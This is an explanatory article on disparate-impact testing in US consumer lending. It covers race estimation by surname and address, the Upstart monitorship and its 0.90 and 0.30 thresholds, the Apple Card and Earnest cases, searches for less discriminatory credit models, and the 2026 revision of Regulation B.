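Employers can ask applicants their race to compare selection rates, even if many don't answer. But under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, US lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home mortgages, for which lenders must collect and report race. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, lenders and regulators estimate each applicant's race to look for disparities, but lenders may not use the estimates to decide who gets credit.

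The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, but it also makes it harder for anyone to find out whether the lender's decisions disadvantage one group more than others.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which health researchers developed. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version that the bureau used to examine lenders. It starts with a census list of 151,671 surnames that gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each one. For example, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. The tester then updates that probability using the applicant's address and Bayes' rule:

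P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

P(area | race) is the share of a group's whole national population that lives in the area. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and that 0.03% of all black adults and 0.01% of all white adults live in the applicant's neighborhood. The probability that the applicant is black is

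(0.5 × 0.03) ÷ (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.75.

White residents outnumber black residents in this neighborhood by nearly two to one, because the country has between five and six times as many white adults as black adults. The estimate is still 75% because a surname held by equal numbers of black and white people must be much more common among black people.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

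The CFPB tested BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicant's race. It had to drop 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the rest, a randomly chosen black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race 95% of the time. But BISG was almost useless for identifying Native American and multiracial applicants. It also estimated that 7.5% of applicants were black when the true figure was 6.2%, probably because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population in the census data.

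### Two ways to use the estimates

Testers use the estimated probabilities of each applicant's race to calculate approval rates for each group. One way is to set a cut-off, often 80%. Applicants with at least an 80% probability of being black then count as black, and testers exclude anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group. The alternative is to weight applicants by their probabilities, so someone with a 75% probability of being black and a 25% probability of being white counts as three-quarters of a black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

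Classifying applicants by a probability cut-off misses many people. In the CFPB's mortgage data, 11,073 applicants had said they were Hispanic. A cut-off of at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic selected 8,314 applicants, but 1,084 of them were not Hispanic, so it found only 65% of the Hispanic applicants.

The method does worse for black applicants, whose surnames are less distinctive. In *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee cited internal CFPB documents showing that it could identify only about 19 of every 100 black applicants. The staff were attacking the bureau's cases against car lenders, which included a $98 million settlement with Ally. The figure is hard to reconcile with the 95% ranking result unless it depends on a high cut-off. A black applicant given a 40% probability of being black would outrank most white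 applicants but miss an 80% cut-off. The CFPB said that it used the probabilities directly, so the criticism applies more to lenders and consultants who use cut-offs.

Missing people matters more when they differ from the people the tester finds, and they often do. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In their example, a richer neighborhood has 70 white and 30 black applicants, and a poorer one has 30 white and 70 black applicants. (They call the groups a and b.) The tester knows only the addresses. With a 50% cut-off, the tester counts everyone in the richer neighborhood as white and everyone in the poorer one as black.

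The lender in Chen's example approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for white applicants and 30% for black applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. The cut-off method estimates the gap at 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40. The table also includes two other lenders in the same neighborhoods.

| Lender's approval rates | True gap, points | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weighting |
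|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0%, regardless of race | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area 90% white and 70% black, poorer area 40% white and 20% black | 40 | 58 | 23 |
| Both areas 80% white and 60% black | 20 | 8 | 3 |

The third lender treats neighbors differently by race, which is the practice fair lending law is most clearly meant to catch. Its true impact ratio is 0.75, but a tester using weighting would calculate 0.96. Weighting assigns a share of every approval in a neighborhood to each race, so it averages away any difference between neighbors. Real BISG estimates are more precise because they also use surnames, so the distortion would usually be smaller.

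Chen and colleagues checked both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, again using only addresses. Cut-offs overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Among black applicants, the cut-offs mainly counted those in heavily black areas, where black applicants were approved less often than elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. A lower cut-off isn't reliably better, because its error was smaller only when two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

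BISG can also exaggerate disparities in prices. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom described an auto industry study in which BISG inflated the difference in interest paid by black borrowers by 87%. The industry had an interest in that result, but Chen's analysis makes it believable for a test that uses a cut-off.

### Attempts to correct the estimates

Weighting can badly understate a gap in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. That study estimated the gap in approval rates at 1.4 percentage points using BISG and weighting, and at 2.3 points using race probabilities based on images of the applicants.

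Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software company Stratyfy, propose a regression of approvals on the race probabilities. For the third lender in the table, the tester would look for a white rate w and a black rate b that fit both neighborhoods:

0.7w + 0.3b = 74%

0.3w + 0.7b = 66%

The solution, w = 80% and b = 60%, is exactly right. But for the first lender, whose approvals depend only on the neighborhood, the same calculation gives approval rates of 175% for white applicants and −75% for black applicants. The method works only if surname and address are unrelated to approval except through race, and addresses are also related to approval through income and wealth.

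Fisher's group therefore suggests estimating race from surnames alone, without the address, using starting probabilities adjusted for income. In a test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, this cut the typical error in the black-white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The data were partly synthetic, so real surnames might not work as well. Dropping the address also makes the estimates less precise, especially for black applicants.

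Their method builds on BIRDiE, a statistical correction developed by McCartan, Robin Fisher and colleagues. They found that it reduced error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. That test didn't involve credit, but the voter file records people's stated race, so researchers can check the estimates against it.

### Measures for approvals, scores and prices

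No single statistic suits every decision a lender makes. Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a consultancy's guide, lists several that testers commonly use together. For approvals, they use the impact ratio. For scores, interest rates and credit limits, which aren't yes-or-no decisions, they often use the standardized mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation for all applicants

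If black applicants are offered an average interest rate of 22%, white applicants are offered 20%, and the standard deviation is 6 points, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the SMD would fall to 0.25, although the gap would still be 2 points. Testers can use the SMD to compare models with different scales, but it doesn't measure what the gap costs borrowers.

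For prices, testers may also want to know how much of the gap remains between similar borrowers. They can estimate this with a regression such as

interest rate = a + g × black + c × credit score + d × income

where "black" is 1 for black borrowers and 0 for white ones, or the BISG probability if race is unknown. The adjusted gap is g. Suppose black borrowers pay 2 points more on average, their credit scores are 40 points lower, incomes are equal, and every 10 points of credit score reduces the rate by 0.4 points. The difference in scores accounts for 1.6 points and g is 0.4.

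Errors in estimated race distort the measured gap between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that when testers assign each person to a single group, the estimated gap becomes a mixture of the true groups' results. Suppose black customers actually pay $100 more than white customers. If 20% of the people labeled black are white, 5% of those labeled white are black, and the mislabeled people are typical of their true groups, the measured gap is $80 − $5 = $75. Using car insurance premiums linked to North Carolina voter records, Xin and colleagues found that the errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the area, so the measured gap could be too small or too large.

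### Where the marks of 0.90 and 0.30 come from

Lenders usually keep their internal tests private. The best public account of their pass marks comes from an agreement involving Upstart, an online platform whose model evaluates borrowers for banks. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected to Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. The three agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

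Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) treats an approval gap as practically significant if the impact ratio is below 0.90, and a gap in interest rates as practically significant if the standardized mean difference (SMD) is above 0.30. Either gap must also be statistically significant at the 5% level. The firm wrote that many financial institutions used these thresholds internally, and that regulators had never prescribed an exact method. The thresholds are therefore industry custom, and a lender that meets them could still lose a lawsuit. Federal courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to show that a disparity is large as well as statistically significant.

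The monitor described 0.90 as a stricter version of the four-fifths rule. It argued that a stricter mark makes sense for an automated credit model because lenders can predict fairly well how changing the inputs will affect approvals and defaults, while employers have much more trouble predicting how a different hiring test would perform. The monitor justified 0.30 only by citing common practice.

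It also used a hypothetical example to defend having a pass mark. One model has an impact ratio of 0.68 for black applicants and 0.99 for women. Another model would raise the ratio for black applicants to 0.88 but lower the ratio for women to 0.98. If every statistically significant disparity counted, the small loss for women could block the large improvement for black applicants.

The two marks differ in strictness. If two groups' scores follow normal distributions 0.3 standard deviations apart and the lender approves half of all applicants, the impact ratio is about 0.79. A score can therefore pass the SMD test and still produce approvals that fail the 0.90 test. If the lender approved 90% of applicants, the same scores would produce a ratio of about 0.94.

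Upstart's results for the first quarter of 2021 show the same kind of disagreement. Black applicants had higher predicted default risks than white applicants. The standardized mean difference (SMD) in risk was within 0.30, but the impact ratio for black applicants' approvals was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, though their impact ratio was above 0.90. The SMDs for interest rates were all within 0.30.

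These figures depend on choices that could hide a disparity. Upstart supplied the race estimates, and because they came from BISG with weighting, they may have understated any gap between neighbors. The monitor also assumed that everyone wanted a loan of the same size and length from one of the more lenient banks on the platform. A stricter bank would probably have had a lower impact ratio for black applicants.

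In its third report on Upstart (2022), Relman Colfax again found a ratio below 0.90 for black applicants. It noted that credit models often fail the test for at least one group, and that failure only triggered a search for a less discriminatory model. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the approval gap was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". That may well explain the gap, but it doesn't show that Upstart needed a model that reproduced it.

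Federal pressure to run such tests has since weakened. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's and that they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal. Goldman Sachs, which made the card's credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. Many people suspected that the algorithm was biased.

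The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analyzed nearly 400,000 applications that New Yorkers submitted between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. They concluded from a regression analysis that men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, and they found no policy of giving women lower limits.

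The bank also explained its decisions on the people who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debts, missed payments and credit scores. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one. The card also didn't allow authorized users, so a spouse who wanted to use it had to apply alone.

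With so many applications, the regression could have detected a very small penalty on women. If half of the applicants were women and the bank approved half of all applicants, a gap of 0.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant almost nine times in ten. The result is therefore good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same recorded finances, at least in New York. Hansson's case was probably not in the data, because he lived in a community property state and New York isn't one.

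The evidence on disparate impact is much weaker. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least five years of credit history, and 700 of 1,000 men but only 560 of 1,000 women qualify, because more couples put their loans in the husband's name than in the wife's. The women's impact ratio is 0.80. Men and women with the same length of history are approved at the same rate, so a regression that includes that variable finds no gap, and the department's finding about equivalent applicants would be true of this bank too.

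The published report doesn't give the raw approval rates, the size of any adjusted gap or the list of variables in the regression. It doesn't explain how investigators knew applicants' sex, or whether they analyzed credit limits separately from approvals, although the most famous complaints were about limits. It doesn't mention any search for a less discriminatory model. The department may have done more than it published, but outsiders can't confirm its conclusion on disparate impact from what it released.

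### Does adjusting for credit variables hide the disparity?

Car loans illustrate the case for adjusting for factors other than race. A dealer may add a markup to the lender's interest rate. The Chicago Fed notes that differences in default risk or negotiating skill could explain part of a price gap. It describes illegal discrimination as charging otherwise identical borrowers different markups because of a trait such as race. A tester has to compare similar borrowers to detect this. The House Republican staff accused the CFPB of refusing to make that comparison even though it knew that other factors contributed to the gaps it found.

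As the first step in testing an automated model, Relman Colfax's monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for credit variables, because adjusting would assume that those variables belonged in the model. A credit score may predict default, but another score might predict it equally well with a smaller disparity. An auditor who adjusts for the first score would not see the disparity it causes, and so would have no reason to look for an alternative.

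In the extreme case, an auditor could adjust for the lender's own risk score. If the score alone determines approval, everyone with the same score gets the same decision. The adjusted gap is then zero whatever went into the score, so a model that subtracted 50 points from every black applicant would pass the audit.

Ordinary credit variables can carry earlier unequal treatment into the regression. The New York department noted that payday lenders don't typically report loans that borrowers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit records. Someone who relies on payday loans because there is no bank nearby can lower their credit score by missing payments but does little to raise it by making them. The department also cited Wells Fargo's 2012 settlement with the federal government over steering black and Latino borrowers to subprime mortgages while similarly qualified white borrowers got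 better loans. Subprime loans are more likely to end in default, so the borrower's later credit score partly reflects the bank's conduct.

The right comparison depends on who or what made the decision. If loan officers or dealers have discretion, the adjusted gap is the better test of whether they treat similar people differently. If an automated model evaluates every applicant, the raw gap should come first, because the auditor is investigating the model's choice of variables. Publishing both would be better still. If a 10-point gap in approvals fell to 1 point after adjustment for length of credit history, the lender would know which variable to examine. It couldn't learn that from the raw gap alone, and the adjusted gap alone would suggest that there was nothing to examine.

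### People who never apply

Every measure described so far covers only people who applied. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black people in a city would qualify for a loan at the same rate, but the lender advertises mainly in white neighborhoods and its staff are unhelpful to black people who ask about loans. As a result, 500 white and 200 black people apply, and the lender approves 60% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.00, even though 300 white people and only 120 black people get loans.

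Discouragement can even improve the ratio. If the only black people who still apply have excellent credit, the lender might approve 70% of them, and their ratio would rise to 1.17. Adjusting for credit variables would not account for the people who were discouraged from applying.

The Upstart monitor left out people who did not meet any partner bank's minimum requirements, such as a minimum credit score, because Upstart's model never assessed them. As a check, it compared the racial make-up of applicants before and after this exclusion in one quarter and found little difference. It did not examine Upstart's marketing. In the Apple Card case, the complaints came mostly from people who had obtained credit elsewhere and were surprised by the decision. Someone with no credit history who expected a rejection would have had little reason to apply, and so would not have been among the 400,000 applicants.

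Application records don't include people who never applied, so testers have to look elsewhere. They can compare the estimated racial makeup of applicants with that of adults in the lender's market, although a difference might reflect demand for the product or competition from other lenders. They can also extend the matched-application test to the stage before anyone applies, by sending pairs of people with similar finances to ask about a loan and recording who gets encouragement, a quote or a call back. The legal rules for credit are also in dispute. In October 2026, two organizations sued the CFPB for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

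## Searching for less discriminatory credit models

An impact ratio compares two groups' approval rates, but it doesn't show whether the lender could have avoided the gap. If another model would predict default about as well and approve more black applicants, the lender has little reason to keep the old one, whether its ratio is 0.75 or 0.92. In a disparate-impact case, such a model would be the less discriminatory alternative that the plaintiff needs to identify at the third step. To find out whether one exists, somebody has to build other models and compare them.

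### Why equally accurate models can have different disparities

For most prediction problems, many models are about equally accurate. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Part of it comes from chance, because training software often draws random samples of the data or processes the records in random order. A lender that runs the same program twice can get two models that make a similar number of mistakes but misjudge different people.

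Suppose 100 white and 100 black people apply for a loan, and 80 of the white and 70 of the black applicants would repay it. Models A and B each reject 10 people who would repay and approve 10 who would default.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants wrongly rejected | 2 | 5 |
| White applicants wrongly approved | 8 | 5 |
| Black applicants wrongly rejected | 8 | 5 |
| Black applicants wrongly approved | 2 | 5 |
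| White approval rate | 86% | 80% |
| Black approval rate | 64% | 70% |
| Impact ratio | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Both models are right about 90% of applicants. Each approves 150 people, 140 of whom would repay, so if every loan has the same size and price, they earn the lender the same profit. A lender that looked only at accuracy could easily adopt Model A without knowing that Model B was possible.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, therefore argue that lenders, employers and landlords should have a legal duty to search for such models and use them. Traditionally, the person complaining has to find the alternative, usually without the lender's data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the same work, proposes shifting part of that burden to the lender at the second step of a case. A lender could not call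 its model necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

Black's group expects a less discriminatory alternative to exist in nearly all cases. That may be true, but a model that raised the ratio only from 0.74 to 0.75 would count as one. A lender has to run a search to find out how much it could raise its own ratio.

### Running a search

A typical search has six steps:

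1. Choose a measure of disparity, a measure of accuracy and the largest loss of accuracy the lender will accept.
2. Build alternatives by dropping or replacing input variables, changing the settings that control training, or changing the training objective so that the software reduces disparity as well as error.
3. Test every alternative on records that played no part in training.
4. Plot the models on a chart of accuracy against impact ratio, and discard any model that another one beats on both.
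5. Choose the remaining model with the highest impact ratio within the accepted loss of accuracy.
6. Check that model on a further set of records.

Replacing a variable in a credit model can be a small change. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give the example of gross income, which can disadvantage older applicants because it ignores differences in tax. A lender could instead count nontaxable income at a higher value.

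Suppose a lender's current model correctly predicts repayment for 88.0% of past borrowers. The lender tries one version that leaves out the length of the applicant's credit history and another retrained with a penalty for disparity. It then applies all three models to recent applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 88.0% | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
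| Without length of credit history | 87.6% | 60% | 53% | 0.88 |
| Retrained with a penalty for disparity | 85.0% | 59% | 56% | 0.95 |

If the lender accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy, it should drop length of credit history from the model. It would then approve 50 more of every 1,000 black applicants and lose 0.4 points of accuracy. A pass mark would have been a poor guide to this choice. The current model passes at 0.80, so the lender would have kept it without looking for a better one. At 0.90 both models fail, even though the one without length of credit history is clearly an improvement.

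The choice depends heavily on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper about applying consumer protection law to algorithms, lists three limits that recur in practice. Some lenders accept a loss of one or two percentage points, while others accept any model within the current one's margin of error. A third group accepts a less accurate model if it still outperforms an earlier version of their own system. If the lender's previous model was 84% accurate, the third limit would allow the retrained model with the ratio of 0.95.

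The law doesn't settle how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be or how much extra it may cost. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, while bank regulators' guidance refers to an "approximately equally effective" one. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development stressed that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not rule an alternative out (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*).

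*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with 35 people who work in or around fair lending, found that lenders' search methods varied widely. A few participants described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1–2%, while others did much less.

Accuracy is also harder to measure than the table suggests, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the current model has been rejecting black applicants who would have repaid, the lender has no repayment records for them, so a new model that would approve them is more accurate but doesn't look it in the data.

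### Showing that no better model exists

A lender may also want to prove that no less discriminatory model is available. Gillis and colleagues designed a search that can do this for linear models, which add up weighted points for each applicant, much like a traditional scorecard. The search either finds a linear model with a smaller disparity or proves that none exists for the data and limits it was given.

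To qualify, an alternative must not reject a larger share of the people who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default. Gillis and colleagues base these conditions on the lender's profit. If the lender advances L and expects R in interest, approving someone who will repay with probability p earns pR − (1 − p)L on average. The lender should therefore approve the applicant when

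p ≥ L ÷ (L + R).

On a $5,000 loan with expected interest of $435, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 5,435, or 92%, so the lender should refuse anyone with a default risk above 8%.

Equal accuracy would be a weaker condition. Suppose an alternative model approves ten more people who repay, but also ten more who default. Its accuracy is the same, but the lender gains $4,350 in interest and loses $50,000 on the defaults.

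Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory models across several tasks in consumer finance data. They required a single model that a lender could use. One earlier method produced a collection of models and picked one at random for each application, so a rejected applicant could reapply until a more favorable model came up.

Their certificate doesn't rule out a better model of another type. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), from researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance, proposes searching across families of models as well as within one, using mortgage lending as its example.

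*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a significance test to check whether there is an alternative model that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. The tester starts by assuming that no such model exists and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. As with the z-test, a result that isn't significant would be weak reassurance when the lender has few records.

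Hays and colleagues address the more practical problem of when a lender can reasonably stop searching. Suppose another model costs $200 to train, and the lender values each percentage point off the approval gap at $10,000. The lender should stop when it expects another model to reduce the gap by less than 200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points. It can't know the expected reduction exactly, so Hays and colleagues developed a way to calculate an upper limit for it from the models trained so far.

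In their tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than 10. This largely answers the complaint that a search could go on forever, but only for repeated runs of one training procedure that the lender fixed in advance. More runs with the same variables won't show what effect a different variable would have.

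### Gains that disappear on new data

Some of the improvement from a search is usually luck. Suppose a lender builds 100 models and tests them on 500 white and 500 black applicants. The models agree about everyone except 100 borderline people in each group, and each model in effect approves a random half of those. All 100 models have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, but on these 1,000 people, the model with the smallest gap will typically show about 6.5 points. If the lender chose that model, it would think it had cut the disparity by about a third, but the expected gap among its next applicants would still be 10 points.

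Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much of the improvement remains on new records. They used two public data sets: Adult, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and German Credit, used to predict who is creditworthy. They trained many versions of each model, picked the one of 100 with the smallest gap on a second set of records, and measured its gap on a third. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table shows how much the chosen model's gap on the third set differed from the average for the 100 models.

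| Model | Adult, points | German Credit, points |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.4 (n.s.) |
| Random forest, retrained on new samples | −1.0 | −0.6 (n.s.) |
| Random forest, retrained with new random seeds | −0.6 | +0.2 (n.s.) |

The gains on Adult were real, and the random forests also became slightly better at prediction. On German Credit, none of the changes was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 in only 0.4% to 1.8% of the trials, about as often as a model picked at random would. A lender with few records can therefore go through the whole procedure and achieve nothing. This doesn't show that searches fail in lending generally, because German Credit is a small data set with almost no gap to begin with.

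Even on the Adult dataset, the chosen random forest was the best of the 100 less than 40% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing lenders for doing so.

People who sue a lender can also benefit from hindsight. With the lender's old records and a list of its applicants, they can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the records and has no disparity among the applicants, because the rule can memorize the right answers. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should accept an alternative model only if the court could reasonably expect it to do as well on new people.

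They are less sympathetic to the defense that accuracy and equal approval rates inevitably conflict. In the example of models A and B, a perfectly accurate model would approve 80% of white and 70% of black applicants, but a model with 90% accuracy could approve both groups at the same rate. It could wrongly reject 7 white and 3 black applicants, wrongly approve 2 white and 8 black applicants, and so approve 75 people from each group. It would make as many mistakes of each kind as models A and B. The conflict begins only above 95% accuracy, which few credit models are likely to reach. However, a lender might not be able to find that model using the information on a loan application.

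### Discrimination hacking

A lender can make an honest mistake by choosing, from 100 models, one that looks fair only by chance. But trying many models, samples or measures and reporting only the one that looks fair is discrimination hacking, which Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall named "D-hacking" in 2024. As Laufer and colleagues summarize it, the three warned that fairness improvements may not carry over to new data, so a rule that relied on training-data results would invite manipulation.

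The choice of measures is probably the easiest thing to manipulate, because the lender doesn't need to change the model. Model A makes 10 mistakes about white applicants and 10 about black applicants, so a lender could truthfully report that it is 90% accurate for both groups and leave out the impact ratio of 0.74. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) demonstrates this kind of selective reporting on real data, as well as the related trick of adding protected traits to the analysis or removing them. For example, a lender with a large racial gap might publish only its results by sex.

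The main protection is to hold back a third set of records for measuring the final result, as Laufer and colleagues did. In the example of the 100 models, this test would probably show that the gap was still about 10 points. The third set works properly only once, because a lender that dislikes the result and goes back for another model has made the set part of the search.

The lender can limit the other choices by writing down the groups, the measures, the accepted loss of accuracy and the stopping rule before it sees any results. It should also report every run, since a ratio of 0.91 means much less after 3,000 attempts than after three.

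Lenders might understandably resist keeping such a record because any rejected model with a smaller gap could become evidence against them. Courts could reduce that fear by judging a search by what the lender knew at the time.

### The disagreement at Upstart

Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lending platform Upstart, searched for less discriminatory alternatives to a model in commercial use. Upstart had already changed how it used education data, the subject of the original complaint. It had stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores and now grouped them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group collectively had the same average as other colleges.

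Black applicants' impact ratio was still below 0.90, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings. It ruled out alternatives that would create a large new disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one. It measured accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers both default and early repayment. A lower score means a more accurate model. In its third report, the monitor concentrated on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

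| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Black applicants' impact ratio | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future models instead. Upstart adopted most of the procedure, including the 0.90 mark as the trigger for a search, but Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much less accurate an alternative model could be.

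An invented example shows the difference between their methods. Suppose both sides test two models on the same five sets of loans and get these error scores:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 80 | 120 | 100 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| Alternative | 84 | 126 | 105 | 95 | 115 | 105 |

The monitor judges the gap against the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points. The alternative is only 5 points worse, so the monitor accepts it. Upstart compares the models set by set. The alternative is worse every time, by 4 to 6 points, which makes chance an implausible explanation, so Upstart rejects it. In the real case, the standard error was 10 points, and the monitor's test allowed Model 2 but not Model 4.

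Upstart's comparison is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate, for the same reason that matched résumés can reveal smaller biases than unmatched ones. But the legal question is whether the alternative would serve the business about as well, and a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. The monitor's method doesn't answer that question very well either. It allows a larger loss of accuracy when the estimate is noisier, so a lender with fewer loans might have to accept a worse model. A limit based on money would be easier to defend, although a 3.6% loss of profit might have counted against Model 2.

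The monitor also tested whether small differences in accuracy last. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, the alternative's score was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline's on two of five subsets.

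This only weakly supports the monitor's position. The monitor had used loans up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so information from the test period had leaked into the alternative model. Relman Colfax disclosed the flaw and said it didn't know whether or how the leak had affected the result.

Upstart argued that the lenders and investors it depends on are highly sensitive to accuracy. In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax replied that alternative models are often somewhat less accurate because the lender has optimized its existing model for accuracy. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and even an elaborate testing program could become "window-dressing". Upstart's experience is also a reason not to assume, as Black's group does, that an equally good alternative is nearly always available.

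Upstart developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds the results back into training. Upstart told the monitor that this method could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify the claim. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use the method for disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80.

### The Earnest settlement

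In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact at all, let alone consider alternatives. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million.

The state's main example was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which people who attended a college default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest used this rate to score applicants for student loan refinancing. An applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because of other people's defaults. The office alleged that using the rate penalized black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The rate is an obvious candidate for the second step of a search, since Earnest could have tested how well its model worked without it.

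The office also alleged a problem that a search would not have fixed: Earnest had designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the refinancing model and had no written policy on when to do so. A lender that trains models on past decisions like these will measure accuracy by how closely each model copies the underwriters, so the most "accurate" model may be the one that best repeats their biases.

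Earnest must now test its underwriting models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. It must keep an inventory of every underwriting model it has used or developed, with the training data and test results for each. For each applicant, it must record the inputs, the prediction, the decision and any later defaults. These requirements come close to making Earnest record every run, and an investigator could use the records to try other models. However, the testing clause sets neither an impact ratio nor an acceptable loss of accuracy, so it doesn't resolve the question Upstart and its monitor disagreed on.

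### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Upstart monitor and the Massachusetts office both treated disparate impact as part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB no longer does. Under its revised Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21, the Act does not impose disparate-impact liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes this change as fulfilling President Trump's mandate in Executive Order 14281.

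The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it restricts special purpose credit programs run by for-profit companies. Such programs let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitorship, with lower rates for some applicants based on their census tract.

The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also contain phrases about the consequences of a practice, and the Supreme Court relied on such a phrase in 2015 when it confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The credit law has no equivalent phrase, and as Gillis and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it covers disparate impact.

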